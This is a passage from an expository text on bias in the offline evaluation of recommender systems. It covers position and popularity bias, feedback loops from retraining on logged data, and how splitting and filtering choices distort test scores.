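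$$P(\text{click at position }k)=q_k\times r.$$

In one of their simulations, a user examines the result at rank $k$ with probability $q_k=1/k$, so the tenth result is examined 10% of the time. The table applies that curve to three songs, each with 1,000 impressions.

| | Position | Chance of a look | Relevance | Expected clicks | Clicks divided by chance of a look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 300 | 300 |
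| Song B | 3 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 200 | 600 |
| Song C | 10 | 1/10 | 0.6 | 60 | 600 |

Song A has the most clicks and the lowest relevance. On held-out clicks, a new recommender that kept A in first place would score higher than one that moved B there, although users would click on B twice as often as A in that position. Dividing each song's clicks by $q_k$, the chance that a user looks at position $k$, restores the right order, but it requires knowing $q_k$.

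One can measure $q_k$ by swapping the top result with the one at position $k$ in a random share of searches. The result that moves down is as relevant as before, so its click rate at position $k$ divided by its click rate at the top estimates $q_k/q_1$. Joachims and colleagues did this for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, with positions 1 to 21. The estimates fell to about 0.12 of the value at the top. To reduce noise, they blended the estimates from the swaps with the overall click rate at each position. That rate also falls with position because the engine puts better results higher, so 0.12 may be too low.

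Swaps also put a worse result on top for some users. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) add that swaps use data inefficiently, and in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* they propose a method that avoids them. They also warn against estimating $q_k$ by modelling relevance at the same time, because an accurate relevance model is as hard to build as a good ranker, and an inaccurate one distorts the estimate.

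The position-based model does not account for trust or mistaken clicks. People may click on a high-ranked result because they trust it more, in which case position affects whether they click on a result they have seen, as well as whether they see it. Users also click by mistake. When Joachims and colleagues simulated users who clicked on 10% of the irrelevant results they examined, about a third of all clicks went to irrelevant results. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, point out that an ordinary log cannot show which clicks are genuine, so methods for filtering out false ones depend on assumptions. A common assumption is that clicks the model predicts poorly are suspect. This can penalise genuine clicks on obscure items, because the model has little data about them.

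### Popular because liked, or popular because shown

Items that the system shows far more than others will collect more interactions whatever their quality. But items can also become popular because many people like them. In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) worked out when popularity is a good guide to what people like and when it is misleading. They define an item's popularity as its number of positive ratings, and its average rating as the share of its ratings that are positive. They then break the chance that a user rates an item into two steps, discovering the item and deciding to rate it.

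The table shows two films under two kinds of discovery. For simplicity, everyone who discovers a film rates it.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would like it | 30% | 60% |
| **Discovery depends on the film, not on taste** | | |
| Users who discover it | 40% | 10% |
| Positive ratings, as a share of all users | 12% | 6% |
| Average rating | 30% | 60% |
| **Discovery depends on taste, not on the film** | | |
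| Users who discover it (40% of those who would like it, 5% of the rest) | 15.5% | 26% |
| Positive ratings, as a share of all users | 12% | 24% |
| Average rating | 77% | 92% |

When discovery depends on the film, perhaps because a studio has advertised A heavily, popularity puts the films in the wrong order and the average rating puts them in the right one. Both measures give the right order when discovery depends only on whether the user would like the film. Cañamares and Castells prove that this second result holds in general, even if people discover or rate more of what they dislike, as long as the chance of a rating does not differ between films for any reason other than whether the user would like them.

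A held-out test rewards popularity in both cases. A recommender that shows everyone the same list gets credit for item $i$ only if the user likes it and the rating is in the test set. Let $\rho$ be the share of ratings used for training. The list with the highest expected score on the held-out ratings, measured by precision@1, then ranks items by

$$\frac{P(\text{liked and rated}\mid i)}{1-\rho\,P(\text{rated}\mid i)}.$$

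The denominator appears because the system does not recommend items that the user has already rated in the training data. If 80% of the ratings are used for training and 5% of users have rated an item, the denominator is 0.96, so it makes little difference. The numerator is the item's popularity. Recommending the most popular items is therefore close to the best an unpersonalised recommender can do on the test, even if advertising alone made those items popular.

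The researchers also averaged over 10,000 random settings of the probabilities, for a catalogue of 3,700 items. On held-out ratings, ranking by popularity looked close to the best possible, and ranking by average rating barely beat random recommendation. In fact, popularity was only slightly better than random, and average rating was better than popularity. Real services will not have probabilities drawn at random, so this result shows only that the standard test can be badly wrong without any unusual conditions.

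To test the theory on real tastes, Cañamares and Castells took about 1,000 random tracks from the streaming service Deezer and recruited about 1,000 people online. Each person listened to about 100 randomly assigned tracks and said whether they liked each one and whether they had heard it before. To imitate an ordinary log, the researchers gave the recommenders only the ratings of tracks that people already knew. They then scored the recommenders on held-out ratings of the same kind and on the random ratings. Recommending by popularity did well on the held-out ratings of known tracks. On the random ratings, it did slightly worse than random recommendation, and the difference in precision@1 was statistically significant.

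The same result held for personalised methods. A nearest-neighbour recommender suggests items that similar users liked. If it adds up the neighbours' ratings, it tends towards popular items, and if it averages them, it tends towards items with a high average rating. The version that adds looked clearly better on ratings of tracks people already knew but was worse on the random ratings. The participants had heard the tracks on the radio, from friends or elsewhere, so the experiment shows how uneven discovery affects a test, but not how much of that unevenness a recommender causes.

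### Five songs that reversed a comparison

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, looked for such reversals in standard data sets. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They illustrate it with a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A succeeded more often than treatment B with small stones (93% against 87%) and with large stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). Doctors had mostly given A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat.

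The researchers argue that exposure confounds comparisons made from a recommender's log, much as stone size confounds comparisons of kidney stone treatments. On Yahoo! R3, they compared Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns to place the items a user has rated above randomly drawn ones, with a matrix factorisation model (MF) that predicts ratings. They split the held-out ratings into those of the five most exposed songs and those of the other 995, and scored the models by NDCG over the full ranking of songs.

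| Test data | Ratings | BPR | MF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out set | 62,341 | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| 995 less exposed songs | 57,467 | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| 5 most exposed songs | 4,874 | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| Stratified score | 62,341 | 0.249 | 0.256 |
| Randomly chosen songs | 54,000 | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR beat MF on the ordinary test by a statistically significant margin, but only because of its large lead on five songs. MF was ahead on the other 995, which account for 92% of the held-out ratings, and also on the random ratings.

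Each model did better in one group, so which does better overall depends on how much weight each group gets. This differs from the kidney-stone example, where one treatment did better in both groups. The true difference between the two models is also tiny, 0.003 on the random ratings. On MovieLens, the researchers found a similar reversal that depended on four films with 1% of the ratings, but that data set has no random ratings, so they could not tell which model was better.

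Their remedy is stratified evaluation. They estimate each item's exposure, group items with similar exposure, score a model within each group, and average the scores, weighting each group by its share of the held-out ratings. In the example, MF's stratified score is $0.92\times 0.250+0.08\times 0.330\approx 0.256$. The five songs still get 8% of the weight, although they make up 0.5% of the catalogue. Weighting by share of the catalogue would have given about 0.220 for BPR and 0.250 for MF, so the method corrects only part of the distortion.

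The researchers then trained 104 models of different algorithms and sizes and ranked them by each kind of test. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each ranking agreed with the ranking on random ratings. On Yahoo! R3, tau was 0.622 for the ordinary test and 0.710 for the stratified one, a reported gain of 14%. On Coat, it rose from 0.202 to 0.283, a reported gain of 40%. This means the share of model pairs in the wrong order fell from about 19% to 15% on Yahoo! R3 and from about 40% to 36% on Coat.

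The gains also depend on the length of the list. On Yahoo! R3 they were large for NDCG@5 (0.599 to 0.700) but not significant for NDCG@10 or NDCG@20. On Coat, leaving out the five most exposed coats worked better than stratifying, with a tau of 0.509 for the full ranking. This was less safe on Yahoo! R3, where it raised tau for the full ranking to 0.722 but lowered it for NDCG@5 to 0.407.

Stratification depends on an estimate of exposure, which Jadidinejad and colleagues calculate from the number of interactions each item received because they lack better information. (Other researchers use the same kind of estimate to reweight individual interactions.) Calculating exposure this way assumes that it is the same for every user and that items with more interactions had more exposure. Stratification therefore groups songs that are popular because people love them with songs that the system pushed,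 although Cañamares and Castells showed that this distinction is decisive. On Coat, the counts come from self-chosen ratings, so they reflect people's choices at least as much as any recommender's.

Khatami and colleagues later found some independent support for stratified evaluation, also on Coat. They trained a model on self-chosen ratings and measured its recall, here the share of highly rated coats that the model identified. Recall was 0.221 on the random ratings, 0.698 on the self-chosen ones and 0.234 after stratification. Their test shows that stratification can bring a score closer to the true one, but it doesn't show whether stratification ranks competing models correctly, because they used only one type of model.

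### Logs that mark recommended interactions

Jadidinejad and colleagues had to infer exposure because, as they noted, no public data set recorded enough about where users' interactions came from. *Project Qualia* (2026) learned which songs belong together from listening histories on Last.fm, which records what people play. These data have a similar gap, since they do not distinguish songs the listener picked from songs a streaming service queued automatically. The patterns may therefore partly reflect the services' recommendation rules, and there is no way to tell how much. *Affective Music Recommendation* (2026) used a log from a company that makes music applications for clinics and consumers. The platform chose every song in that log, so whether a user played a song is a poor sign of whether they would have wanted it.

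In *Yambda-5B*, Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released 4.79 billion interactions between one million users and 9.39 million tracks on the streaming service Yandex Music, covering about 11 months. The data include both organic interactions, in which the user found the track independently, and interactions that came from the service's recommendations. A flag on each interaction shows which kind it is.

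| | Total | From recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Listens | 4,649,567,411 | 48.7% |
| Likes | 89,334,605 | 42.3% |
| Dislikes | 11,579,143 | 48.5% |
| Withdrawn likes | 32,944,520 | 5.0% |

In a random sample of these listens, almost half would be of tracks that Yandex's own system had picked. A new model tested on that sample would get credit for agreeing with the system it might replace. The two kinds of listening also seem to differ, with about 17 likes per 1,000 recommended listens and 22 per 1,000 organic ones, though both have 2.5 dislikes per 1,000. People who search for a song may already know they like it, so the lower rate of likes does not show that the recommendations were poor.

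Yambda flags each listen as organic or recommended, so a researcher can score a model separately on the two kinds and see whether its lead over a rival depends on the recommended listens. The organic listens are not a random sample of users' tastes either, because people can search only for what they have heard of, possibly through an earlier recommendation. The data also do not record which tracks the service offered but the user never played, so a missing listen can mean that the user was not offered the track, overlooked it or did not want it.

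## What happens when a recommender is retrained on its own log

A new recommender trained on a log like Yambda's, where almost half the listens came from the old recommender, learns partly from the old system's choices, and its own recommendations then shape the next log. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt call the resulting distortion algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). Users' tastes affect both what the system recommends, through their past behavior, and what they do next, so a log does not show how much of their behavior the recommendations caused.

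### The loop, step by step

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe the process as a procedure that repeats in rounds. In round $t$, the service goes through these steps:

1. Recommend. The current model, with fitted parameters $\hat\Theta_{t-1}$, determines the recommendations $A_t$.
2. Record. Users respond, and the service adds their responses $R_t$ to the log.
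3. Retrain. The service fits new parameters $\hat\Theta_t$ to the whole log.
4. Return to step 1 with the new parameters.

Developers usually set aside the test set just before step 3, but the contamination happens in step 1. That step determines which user-item pairs can produce a response, and so it sets the observation probability $p_{ui}$ for the round. A random split does not change this probability.

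Standard practice pools the data from all rounds as if the rounds were independent. Krauth and colleagues point out that, in general, they are not:

$$P(R_1,\dots,R_t\mid A_1,\dots,A_t)\neq\prod_{s=1}^{t}P(R_s\mid A_s).$$

Later recommendations carry information about earlier responses, unless the service always recommends at random. If a service stopped recommending a song after the first week, the song probably got a poor response that week, perhaps only by chance.

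### Two items and one unlucky start

Suppose a service has one slot to fill and two items to choose from. Users click on item A in 10% of showings and on item B in 12%, but the service has to estimate these rates by showing each item 100 times. By chance, A gets 13 clicks and B gets 9. The service is greedy, meaning it always shows the item with the highest estimated click rate, so from then on it shows only A.

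| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| True click rate | 10% | 12% |
| Clicks in the first 100 showings | 13 | 9 |
| Further showings | 10,000 | 0 |
| Expected further clicks | 1,000 | 0 |
| Estimated click rate at the end | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Expected impressions in a random 20% test set | 2,020 | 20 |
| Expected clicks in that test set | 203 | 2 |

More showings corrected A's estimate, which started too high, but the service stopped collecting the data that would have corrected B's, which started too low. Greedy retraining tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates. Here the service loses two clicks per 100 showings, or about 17% of the clicks that B would have brought in. An item with a true click rate of 12% gets nine or fewer clicks in 100 showings about 23% of the time, so this mistake doesn't require extraordinary bad luck.

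The held-out test can't detect the loss, because with 20 impressions the standard error of B's click rate is about 7 percentage points, and the gap between the two items is 2 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that B's click rate is above 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require roughly 1,900 impressions of B. Holding out a larger share of the log would not help, because all 100 impressions of B come from the same unlucky start, and testing on all of them would give the same wrong estimate of 9%.

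Scoring by held-out clicks makes the old choice look even better. A recommender that shows everyone A matches about 99% of the clicks in the test set, and one that shows everyone B matches about 1%. If the service ran for a million more impressions instead of 10,000, B's share of the test impressions would fall from 1% to 0.01%.

Chaney and colleagues argue that held-out tests on public data sets also favour recommenders that resemble the one in use when the log was collected. MovieLens uses collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on other users' behaviour, so they expect such methods to do well on MovieLens data. They did not measure the size of this advantage. Jadidinejad and colleagues report that their earlier study, which used random exposure data for comparison, found a strong correlation between the deployed model and new models trained or evaluated on its log.

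### Do users become more alike?

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users to test whether a feedback loop also affects the variety of what people choose. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item. The choice depended on how much the user expected to like each item, multiplied by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ was the item's position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place therefore had 16% of the weight of an equally attractive item in first place.

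The researchers compared recommenders that used popularity, item attributes, social networks or matrix factorisation. They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that knew every user's true preferences. In one set of runs, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and then observed another 50. In the other, they ran ten starting rounds and then retrained each recommender in every one of the next 90.

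To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user according to the recommender. They then calculated each pair's Jaccard index, the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 90 items each and 30 in common would score $30/150=0.2$. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway, so the researchers subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender.

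After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one raised it above that level. The overlap kept growing with more rounds, without a corresponding gain in utility, the simulation's measure of how much users benefited from their choices. Users who benefited less generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Matrix factorisation and the attribute-based method had similar effects on overlap, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

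On average, these simulated users knew 98% of an item's value to them before choosing. A recommender could therefore do little except move good items up the list, whereas real services also introduce people to items they know nothing about.

Krauth and colleagues questioned whether the loop caused the overlap. To separate the effect of feedback from any tendency of the model itself, they compared a recommender that learned from responses to its own recommendations with one that used the same model but learned from responses to randomly chosen items. In a simulation built from MovieLens ratings, feedback did make recommendations more alike across users. In their version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, however, the recommender that learned from random items produced more similar recommendations than the one in the loop. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Krauth and colleagues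 measured overlap in what the system recommended and Chaney and colleagues measured overlap in what users chose. Still, the result suggests that matrix factorisation can make recommendations more alike even without a loop.

The effect also varies with the data. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight algorithms, starting from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the Last.fm listening histories of 366. In each simulation, they set a fixed value, from 0 to 100%, for the share of choices that users made from the recommender's top 20. The simulated users made their other choices from a mix of popular items, their own past favourites and unfamiliar items.

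On the Amazon data, demand generally became more concentrated as reliance on recommendations increased. With SpectralCF, an algorithm that analyses the network of users and items, the Gini index of purchases across items rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance, one of the largest changes. On Last.fm, the changes were small.

At the end of the two years, users who had relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But each person's consumption became less varied over time, whatever their level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop reduces individual variety. The loop can't be the only cause, though, because the decline also appeared when users ignored the recommender completely. The rule for independent choices, which sends simulated users back to popular and familiar items, probably causes some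 of the decline.

### Correcting for the loop

Recommending at random would break the loop but make the service unappealing to users. Krauth and colleagues instead propose correcting the training step with a method they call causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). In their account of the loop, past responses affect new recommendations only through the fitted parameters $\hat\Theta_{t-1}$. The service can use these parameters to compute how likely it was to make each recommendation. Weighting each response by one over that probability makes the training data resemble the responses to random recommendations.

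Weighting works only if every recommendation had some chance of being made, a condition called positivity. The greedy service in the example does not meet this condition. Once it drops B, the probability of showing B is zero, and weighting cannot make up for the missing responses.

Many services also break the condition by never recommending the same item to a user twice. CAFL can handle this if each user-item pair had a chance of recommendation in at least one round. It then uses the response from that round to stand in for the rounds in which the pair was unavailable. Suppose that there are $N$ user-item pairs and that the system recommends one new pair per round. After $t$ rounds, a pair that it recommended in round $s$ with probability $P$ has the weight

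$$W=\frac{N}{N-s}\left(t-s+\frac{N-t}{N-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{P}\right).$$

With 100 pairs and ten rounds, CAFL gives a pair picked in round 2 a weight of 100 if $P$ was 1/99, the probability of picking it at random from the 99 remaining pairs. The weight is about 17 if $P$ was 0.10 and about 194 if $P$ was 0.005. A pair with $P = 0.005$ therefore gets 11 times the weight of a pair with $P = 0.10$, compared with 20 times under plain inverse weighting.

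The correction also assumes that recommending one item does not affect a user's rating of another in the same round, and that a user's response to an item stays the same over time. The researchers suggest an extension for changing tastes. The correction further assumes that past behavior affects recommendations only through the model, which is hard to ensure on a real service. In the notification system that Khatami and colleagues studied, for example, a daily limit on messages also influenced who received what.

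Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The recommender was ten times as likely to pick an item from a user's top 100 as any other untried item. They trained a matrix factorisation model on 20 responses per user and tested it on 20 randomly chosen items per user. The mean squared error was 2.001 without a correction, 1.990 with weights based only on item popularity, 1.896 with the best earlier method and 1.818 with CAFL. The conditions were favourable because the simulation supplied the exact recommendation probabilities and gave every untried item a chance of selection. In their other simulations, a model trained on responses to random items still beat CAFL in most cases.

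Older logs seldom contain such probabilities. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) set out assumptions under which one can identify the items that a feedback loop has affected.

### When recommendations change the ratings themselves

In all the simulations so far, users have fixed tastes and report them faithfully, so the loop only affects which responses enter the log. But recommendations can also change the responses. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked MovieLens users to re-rate films. Some films appeared with a predicted rating, which had sometimes been deliberately raised or lowered. Users' new ratings shifted towards the displayed predictions.

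*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on the effect. In the first two, participants watched a television programme and rated it after seeing a predicted rating that the researchers had set. High predictions led to higher ratings than low ones. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the prediction as information and did not just repeat it. In the third experiment, larger distortions of the predicted rating shifted participants' ratings further.

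Such shifts make the system that displayed the predictions look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would rate a film 3, but the old system displays 4.5 and the user moves a third of the way towards it, so the log records 3.5. The old system's error then appears to be 1 instead of 1.5, while a new model that correctly predicts 3 appears to be off by 0.5. Weighting the rating by its observation probability would not fix this, because the recorded value has changed.

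Over many rounds, recommendations could change users' tastes as well as their stated opinions. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analysed a mathematical model of this possibility in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. A user's interest in an item changes after the system shows it, and the loop degenerates if interests keep moving further from where they began. They distinguish the user's changing interests, which can create an echo chamber, from the system's narrowing selection, which can create a filter bubble. In the model, showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones to the pool both slow the degeneration. These conclusions depend on the assumption that exposure shifts interests, which a log can't confirm because it contains only the resulting choices.

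### Exploration, organic traffic and evidence from live services

Few services are as greedy as the one in the two-item example. Many set aside some showings for exploration, recommending items to learn about them even when others have higher estimates. If the example service had used 1% of its 10,000 further showings for B, B would have had an expected 21 clicks from 200 total showings. That rate of 10.5% would be enough to overtake A, but there would still be about a 45% chance that B's estimate remained too low to overtake A. With 5% of showings, that chance would fall to about 12%.

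Organic traffic also provides data about items that the system neglects, although responses from people who searched for an item can make it look better than it is. Some services get less organic traffic than recommended traffic. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations at about 80%, citing sources that include a 2015 paper.

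A changing catalogue limits how long any one mistake can last, because old items leave. But new items can have an unlucky start too, and in Chaney and colleagues' simulations the loop made users more alike even though ten new items arrived in every round.

An experiment on a short-video platform shows how much a recommender can fail to capture about its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for several weeks afterward.

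Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. In their account, these users rarely came across it, so the system had little evidence that they liked it, as with item B. Their responses to the campaign's boosted videos provided that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more related videos. Changes in users' feeds after the campaign fit this explanation. However, the experiment randomised who saw the boosted videos but not whether the algorithm learned from the responses, so some of the lasting effect could come from a new interest in celebrities.

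*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* analyses how feedback loops in a matrix factorisation recommender can reinforce a user's existing preferences until the system mostly shows one kind of content. In a related live experiment, Facebook (2021) lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen many of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the system had been showing these users so many of the videos that even engagement suffered, but it does not show that retraining was the cause.

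Evidence from Netflix suggests that recommenders do not necessarily concentrate demand. In an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025, the company kept one group on a frozen version of its algorithms, while another group received every improvement as it came out. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, which falls as viewing spreads out. With the improved algorithms, the index was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays, and viewing time was 0.37% higher. The gains went mainly to moderately popular titles, at the expense of the top 5%, while the less popular half of the catalogue changed little.

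Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little data about the others. A better algorithm needs less data to identify a good match. In the two-item example, it might infer from users' responses to similar items that B's 9 clicks in 100 showings were bad luck. The least popular titles may have too little data, or too small an audience, for such improvements to matter. The experiment can't measure the effect of the loop itself, however, because it compared newer algorithms with older ones rather than a service that retrains on its own log with one that does not.

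Netflix also monitors its recommenders for problems of this kind. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, describe an exploration system that records the probability of each selection. Netflix uses these records to estimate how much engagement it would lose if it replaced an item with the recommender's next-best choice. Raw click rates, which also depend on position, don't measure this loss. In one case, the estimate dropped suddenly for one item while similar items stayed stable. The team traced the drop to an error in the training data, which had misattributed positive responses to the item. If left uncorrected, such an error could reinforce itself, because the recommender shows an underrated item less often and so collects less data that could correct the error.

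## How splitting, filtering and sampling candidates change what is measured

To turn a log into a test, a researcher decides which interactions to hide, which users and items to keep, and which items the model must rank. Each decision can change the scores, or even which model scores best, without any change to the models. Papers often describe these choices unclearly. Mancino and colleagues surveyed 517 papers and found similar labels used for splits that set up different experiments.

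### Learning from the future

A random split ignores dates, so a researcher may train a model on what a user did in 2022 and test it on what the same user did in 2018. A leave-one-out split prevents this within each user's history by holding out the last interaction and training on the earlier ones. The Netflix Prize used a similar design, holding out each customer's last nine ratings. But users' last interactions fall on different dates, so the model can still train on other users' interactions that happened after the one it is tested on. This matters because most recommenders learn about one user from the behaviour of others.

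*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses a timeline of three users to explain the problem. In the version below, held-out interactions are in bold, and films 4 to 7 came out after 2018.

| User | Rated in 2018 | Rated in 2020 | Rated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Films 1, 2, **3** | | |
| Ben | Films 1, 2 | Films 4, **5** | |
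| Carla | | Film 4 | Films 6, **7** |

Ana and Ben have two films in common, and Ben and Carla have one. A model trained on all the ratings that are not in bold can therefore link Ana to Carla and recommend film 6 to Ana for a test dated 2018, four years too early. That recommendation cannot match film 3, so it takes up a place in the list and lowers the score. The leak can also raise the score. If film 3 was obscure in 2018 and became a hit in 2020, the later ratings move it up Ana's list, although no live system could have used them in 2018.

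Ji and colleagues measured the effect on ten years of data from MovieLens, Yelp and two categories of Amazon reviews. For users whose last interaction fell in year 5, they held out that interaction. They trained four models on data up to the end of year 5, then retrained them with one more year of data each time, up to year 10, keeping the test interactions the same.

All four models recommended items that did not yet exist at the time of the test. When trained on all ten years of data, NeuMF, a neural-network model, did so in 2,655 of its 13,040 recommendations for Amazon electronics, or about 20%. The problem was much smaller on MovieLens, where no model made more than 993 such recommendations out of 63,420.

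Adding training data from after year 5 raised NeuMF's NDCG@20 on Amazon music by 40% to 90%, depending on how many years the researchers added. On Yelp, it lowered the NDCG@20 of SASRec, a model that reads each user's history in order, by 1% to 29%. On Amazon electronics, SASRec moved from last place to second once the training data included all ten years. The best model stayed the same on MovieLens and Yelp but changed on the two Amazon data sets. Those had only 829 and 652 test interactions, so chance may explain some of the changes there. Because adding later years also added more data, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

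Sun (2022), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, argues that ignoring dates also distorts the simplest baseline, which recommends the most popular items to everyone. A bestseller list covers the past week or month, but in most studies "popular" means popular over the whole training set, which may span ten years. Sun cites earlier work on MovieLens in which a popularity baseline that used the real-world definition performed at least 70% better. A weak baseline makes every new model look better by comparison. Of 88 papers from the 2020 to 2022 meetings of the main conference on recommender systems, 59.1% used random or leave-one-out splits.

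### Splitting the log at one date

The usual remedy is a global temporal split, which trains on all users' interactions before a single date and tests on interactions after it. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined how this works for sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from their ordered history. Of 75 recent papers on such models, 77.3% used a leave-one-out split, and only 6.7% combined a global temporal split with next-item prediction.

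After splitting the data by date, evaluators must still choose which interactions to test on, because a user may have dozens after that date. Gusak and colleagues' reference test covers each of these interactions in turn, giving the model everything the user did before it. They consider this closest to how live systems work, but it takes a lot of computation. On eight data sets, they scored three models, each with more than 100 settings, using the reference test and five tests that need less computation. The table gives Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the ranking from each of the other tests, based on NDCG@10 and averaged over the data sets.

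| Test | Agreement with the reference (tau) |
|---|---|
| One random interaction after the date | 0.91 |
| Last interaction after the date | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out, with no common date | 0.71 |
| First interaction after the date | 0.62 |
| All interactions after the date, as one set | 0.43 |

A tau of 0.71 means that leave-one-out reversed the order of about one pair in seven. The first interaction after the date does badly because the date usually falls between a user's visits, so that interaction starts a new visit. In data from the music service Zvuk, the median gap before that first interaction was about four days, compared with 14 seconds between interactions in general.

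These figures may overstate the harm to published comparisons, because leave-one-out gave rankings close to the reference when Gusak and colleagues compared only the best setting of each model. The reference also rests on a judgement about what is realistic, and the study did not check that judgement against live users.

One drawback of splitting at a single date is a smaller and less typical set of test users. When 10% of interactions came after the date, the test sets included only 10% to 44% of users, because everyone who had already left was excluded.

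The second is drift. In a MovieLens data set of 20 million ratings, the last 10% of interactions covered 1,100 days, so a model trained once had to predict choices up to three years ahead. Holding out only the last 2.5% shortened the period to 201 days but left only about 4% of users in the test.

A model that relies on personal history has no data on a user who has just arrived. Gusak and colleagues therefore did not test the first interaction of users who joined after the split date, so their scores do not cover a newcomer's first recommendation.

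With a temporal split, the model can also miss the latest trends if researchers choose its settings on a validation set taken from the period just before the test. On Amazon beauty products, SASRec scored an NDCG@10 of 0.022 when trained without the validation period and 0.040 after retraining with it. However, leave-one-out does not always leave more training data than a temporal split. On data sets with about eight interactions per user, it holds out one for validation and one for testing, which leaves about 75% for training.

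Ji and colleagues propose going through the log in date order instead, updating and testing the model as interactions arrive. A simpler version retrains the model every week and tests it on the next week's data. This reduces drift and uses recent data, but requires models that take little compute to update.

None of these designs corrects for how the interactions entered the log, which is as selective after the date as before it.

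### Removing users and items with few interactions

Researchers often discard sparse data before splitting the log, and Mancino and colleagues found that such filters dominate data preparation. A common one is k-core filtering, which removes users and items with fewer than $k$ interactions and repeats until everything left has at least $k$. It has to repeat because one removal can lead to others. For example, if a user has rated exactly five items and one of those items has only four ratings, a 5-core filter removes the item. That leaves the user with four ratings, so the filter removes the user as well. Each of the user's other items then loses a rating and may fall below five.

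Filtering changes the target population. Suppose that 700 of a service's 1,000 users have fewer than five interactions, and that two models find the held-out item at these rates:

| | Users | Hit rate of model A | Hit rate of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five interactions | 700 | 10% | 20% |
| Five or more interactions | 300 | 30% | 25% |
| All users | 1,000 | 16% | 21.5% |

Model B is better for the service as a whole, but with the first group filtered out, A scores 30% on the test and B scores 25%. These figures are correct for established users but not for everyone.

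Parajuli and colleagues cite research showing that such filters can remove a large share of users and make results look better, because algorithms do worse on the users who were left out. Koren likewise remarks that people who rate few films are harder to predict. This pattern may not hold everywhere. Sun describes a study in which users with many interactions received worse recommendations than users with few, across several models and four data sets.

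Removing sparse items can also hide the effects of a feedback loop. In the earlier example of a service that stopped showing item B after an unlucky start, B ended with nine clicks. A 10-core filter would delete B, so a model could no longer get credit in the test for recommending it. If the researcher applies the filter before splitting the log, it also counts interactions from the test period, so a user's later activity can affect whether that user stays in the data.

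Some public data sets come already filtered. Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, note that MovieLens includes only users with at least 20 ratings, and that a popular set of Amazon music reviews is a 5-core, meaning every user and item in it has at least five reviews. Their third data set, purchases on the game platform Steam, appears to be unfiltered. They simulated users' complete tastes and the resulting logs, tuned the simulations to resemble each data set, and compared a perfect recommender with a list of the most popular items. In the simulations that best fitted MovieLens and Amazon, the held-out test ranked the perfect recommender higher in at least 89 of 100 runs on every measure. In the one that best fitted Steam, it did so in all 100 runs when scored by precision, but in only five when scored by recall and in none when scored by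 the position of the first relevant item. The three data sets differ in other ways too, so the simulations do not show that filtering caused the difference, but they give a reason not to assume that a test that works on filtered data will work on a full log.

### Ranking against a random handful

Scoring every item in a large catalogue for every user takes time, so many researchers rank the held-out item against a small random sample, often 100, of negatives (items the user has not interacted with).

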